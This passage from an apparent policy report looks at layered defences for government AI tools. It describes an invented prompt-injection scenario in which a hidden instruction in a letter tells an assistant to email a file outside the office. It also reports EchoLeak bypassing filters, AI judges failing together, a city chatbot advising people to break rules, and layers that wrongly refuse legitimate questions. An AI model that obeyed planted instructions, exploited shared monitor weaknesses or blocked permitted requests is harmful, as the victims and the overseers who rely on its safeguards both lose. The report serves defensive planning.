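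The House passed its version of the full defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Güngör, *US House passes 2027 defense authorization bill*, 2026). As of 17 November, the programme was not yet law because Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and defence spending to be settled at the same time (Defense Daily, *Kaine*), so a budget dispute could also delay the reporting programme. Negotiators could also remove the section. If Congress does not pass the bill before new members take their seats in January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce the proposal.

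## Whether several imperfect layers add up to strong protection

Testing, training, access limits and incident response all let some failures through. Supporters of layered defence argue that a failure has to get past every layer to do its full harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to preventing infection, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are all imperfect but together can reduce the risk substantially.

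The psychologist James Reason pictured layers of defence as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes in the slices line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes in Reason's model as opening and closing at random. That randomness suits medical mistakes better than attacks, because an attacker searches for a path through the holes. The researchers who built EchoLeak got past three of Microsoft's filters by finding a gap in each.

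How much several imperfect layers protect a system depends on whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. The ten will all fail only once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they fail in the same conditions, which is ten times as often as the single safeguard.

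Multiplying the separate miss rates is therefore correct only if the layers fail independently. Otherwise, each rate has to be the rate among the cases that the earlier layers missed. For three layers, A, B and C:

chance that all three miss = (A's miss rate) × (B's miss rate when A has missed) × (C's miss rate when A and B have missed)

### An invented example

Suppose a claimant's letter contains a hidden instruction to email another person's file to an outside address. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the benefits office's filter misses 10% of such letters, the caseworker misses the problem 80% of the time, and the access limits fail in 30% of cases.

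| Situation | Filter misses | Caseworker misses | Access limits fail | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layers fail independently | 10% | 80% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Letters that pass the filter also look more normal to the caseworker | 10% | 95% | 30% | 2.9% |
| The attacker has already found text that passes the filter | 100% | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| The same attacker, after the office corrects half of the faulty permissions | 100% | 80% | 15% | 12% |

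An attacker can also try more than once. With a 2.4% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.976⁵⁰).

However, attempts against the same office may not be independent. The 30% might mean that three offices in ten have badly set permissions, while the limits in the other seven always hold. In that case, 50 letters to one office have only about a 30% chance of success, because the assistant cannot open a file it has no access to, however many letters arrive. An attacker who writes to 50 different offices still has about a 70% chance of getting into at least one.

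### When one cause defeats several layers

In engineering, a common-cause failure is a single event that disables several safeguards. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, a tsunami knocked out the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that AI developers should follow the nuclear industry's strict definition of layered defence, which requires independent layers. People in cybersecurity often use the term more loosely for layers that overlap.

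*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety work at the Large Hadron Collider, treats the common cause as a separate part of the calculation. For two layers with miss rates q₁ and q₂, and a common cause that defeats both with probability c, the chance that both fail is:

c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

If the benefits office's filter and access limits failed independently, both would fail at once in 3% of cases. A common cause that defeats both in 5% of cases raises this to nearly 8%. Removing the common cause would bring the risk back to 3%, while perfecting the filter against everything else would still leave it at 5%, so the office would do better to remove the common cause.

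Many of an agency's tools may run on one supplier's model. GenAI.mil opened with only Google's Gemini, and an agency may also use its main supplier's models to filter inputs or review an AI agent's actions. There is good evidence that AI safeguards tend to miss the same things.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards that check an agent's proposed actions before they run. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. Fixed rules missed 13.4% of these, and an AI judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, very close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. On the same assumption, two AI judges that each missed 10.5% would together have missed 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%. Both were Anthropic models, though pairing judges from different suppliers helped little.

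Yang also found that improving one layer may not improve overall protection. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rules' own miss rate by a fifth, but every panel of three AI judges had already caught the extra actions these rules caught.

Yang's tests included no attackers who adapted to the safeguards, and the developers had tuned the rules on some of the test cases. On a set of less familiar tasks, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions. Yang could not tell how far the judges shared a weakness and how far some actions were simply hard to judge. Either way, a second AI judge gives an agency less protection than its own accuracy suggests.

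Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that measuring safeguards one at a time understated how many attacks got through all of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which 48 versions of one program, written by 23 AI models, shared many failures. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, so shared failures may become more common.

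*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates a panel of three AI reviewers that fails if any two are wrong. Giving the reviewers a shared fault raised the rate of unsafe outcomes from about 1% or less to between 82% and 99.6%, depending on the fault. The simulation does not measure how often shared faults occur.

An agency should therefore avoid using a model to guard itself, a practice *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) advises against. Telling the model to ignore hidden instructions does not add a separate layer of defence either.

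Exempting senior staff from security rules can remove several layers at once. In the invented example, if an official's account skips both the filter and the access limits, 80% of attacks succeed. Senior officials often have access to more sensitive files, and junior security staff may be reluctant to challenge them. The exception that let CISA's acting director use ChatGPT illustrates the danger, but it is only one case, and the general claim that such exemptions weaken protection rests mainly on argument.

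A rushed launch can weaken testing, training and the correction of permissions, because all three take time. Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Defense Department, told all staff on launch day to work GenAI.mil into their routines "immediately". Hale reports that the department's technology chief was still encouraging people to use it in June 2026. These reports show pressure to use the tool, but not that anyone skipped a safeguard because of it.

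Some evidence comes from nuclear security. US regulators ordered nuclear power plants to increase security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) warns that hurried expansion can mean longer shifts, weaker background checks and less training. He cites interviews with guards and other information suggesting that these problems occurred at some plants. Dung and Mai similarly argue that AI developers may be unwilling to accept the cost of any safety method, but they do not test this.

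Users may relax when they are told a tool is "secure". Some Pentagon staff suspected that the first pop-up invitation to GenAI.mil was a cybersecurity test, until posters and an email from Hegseth calling the platform "secure" reassured them. The platform was genuine and reminded users to check its answers, but staff could easily take "secure" to mean "accurate".

Lopez's account does not show that anyone checked less carefully as a result. The closest evidence is probably the trial in which doctors resisted far less of the AI's wrong advice when it came with a citation. That suggests that signs of reliability can make people less wary, but the trial did not test the word "secure".

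### How to divide a limited budget

One view is that most of the money should be spent on access limits. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends fixed controls outside the model wherever they are sufficient, such as read-only access, lists of permitted destinations and limits on transactions.

The invented example supports this view for hidden instructions. If the layers are independent, halving any one layer's miss rate halves the number of successful attacks, so the best choice depends on what each improvement costs. A better filter would help only until an attacker found a way past it, but correcting half of the faulty permissions would still halve the damage after that.

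Training looks like a poor use of time against this attack. The UC San Diego phishing course reduced failures by about a tenth. A similar effect here would reduce the caseworker's misses from 80% to 72% and the overall rate from 2.4% to about 2.2%. An hour of training for each of 10,000 employees would take about as much time as six full-time staff work in a year, and that time could instead be spent correcting a lot of permissions.

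The opposing view is that the agency should spread its money, because it faces several kinds of failure and does not know its layers' miss rates in advance. Access limits, for example, will not correct a wrong appeal deadline, and they may be weaker than the people who set them believe. An agency can discover that weakness only by testing them.

Extra safeguards sometimes make people less careful, which is an argument against spreading money across several layers. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could reduce security, partly because each guard may rely on the others. Bunn replied that nobody knew how strong this effect was. In one of Sagan's models, every extra guard reduced each guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six was useless. Bunn changed the model so that each extra guard reduced effectiveness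 by 15% of its current level, and the larger force was no longer useless.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later found support for two of Sagan's three explanations, but only in a simulation. Bunn's proposal to collect data from realistic attack exercises is more useful to an agency than either model. For instance, caseworkers might check letters less carefully if they know that a second person will review them. The agency could test this by planting the same errors in letters with and without a second reviewer.

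The two views on the budget are easier to reconcile if the agency starts with a small test of every layer. It could send 1,000 malicious letters through a copy of the system and test all of them against the access limits, including those the filter stops. Suppose the filter misses 100 letters and the access limits fail on 30% of all 1,000. If the access limits also fail on about 30 of the 100 letters the filter missed, the two layers look independent. If they fail on 80, the layers probably share a weakness, and the agency should fix that before buying another filter. Dung and Mai would likewise often favour a safeguard that fails in different conditions from the rest over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions.

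### What adds most for each use

The right division of staff time also depends on what the tool does. The table suggests how an agency might divide 100 days. The numbers are judgements, and an agency should change them when its own tests show where the failures are.

| Use | Red teaming and other tests | Training and time for checking | Access limits and other cyber hygiene | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
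| Drafting | 20 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Public chatbot | 50 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Agent with access to records | 25 | 10 | 50 | 15 |

**Drafting.** Careful checking by staff adds the most protection here, because the main danger is false content and the person using the draft is best placed to catch it. Most of the 50 days should go to checking important documents and having a second person review a sample, since short courses alone have had little effect in other fields. Tests can show which kinds of document contain the most errors, so staff know where to look.

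For a public chatbot, testing adds the most protection, because no trained employee sees the answer before the public does. New York City's MyCity chatbot advised businesses to break housing and employment rules, as Patil (2026) notes in *CivicShield*. Caseworkers should therefore test the chatbot with questions people really ask, and the agency should restrict it to topics it handles well. The chatbot should not have access to private records, which makes its permissions fairly simple. Incident response also needs a large share of the effort, because the agency may have to correct advice that thousands of people have already read.

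Defences against attacks can still let wrong advice through. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) proposes screening the user's message, restricting which instructions the model may follow, and checking the answer for signs that an attack has succeeded. If a user asks an honest question and the model answers it wrongly, the exchange could pass all three layers.

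Extra layers also cause more mistaken refusals, because any one layer can block a legitimate question. Patil estimates that the seven layers of a proposed government chatbot would wrongly refuse 7.8% of legitimate questions if each layer could block a question on its own. Letting some layers raise a warning instead, and blocking only when warnings accumulate, would reduce the estimate to about 2.6%.

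Patil also estimates that 0.045% of attacks would get through if the layers failed independently, and 8.2% if their failures were strongly correlated. Both figures are assumptions rather than measurements. In a simulation, four of the seven layers together missed 27% of attacks. All seven might do better, but an agency should not plan around the 0.045% estimate.

For an agent with access to records, access limits add the most protection because a mistake or an attack can immediately change or expose files. The red team should focus on breaking those limits. Published attack success rates are too high for an agency to rely on the model to refuse malicious instructions.

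Human approval adds protection only if someone really checks the request. One of the AI judges in Yang's tests referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. The judge's miss rate was 1.4% if every referral counted as a catch, but 9.8% if none did.

A tool can move from one of these uses to another without anyone buying a new system. A drafting assistant becomes an agent with access to records if a clerk connects it to email and case files. The agency should set limits on that access before allowing the connection, even if the assistant has drafted letters safely for a year.
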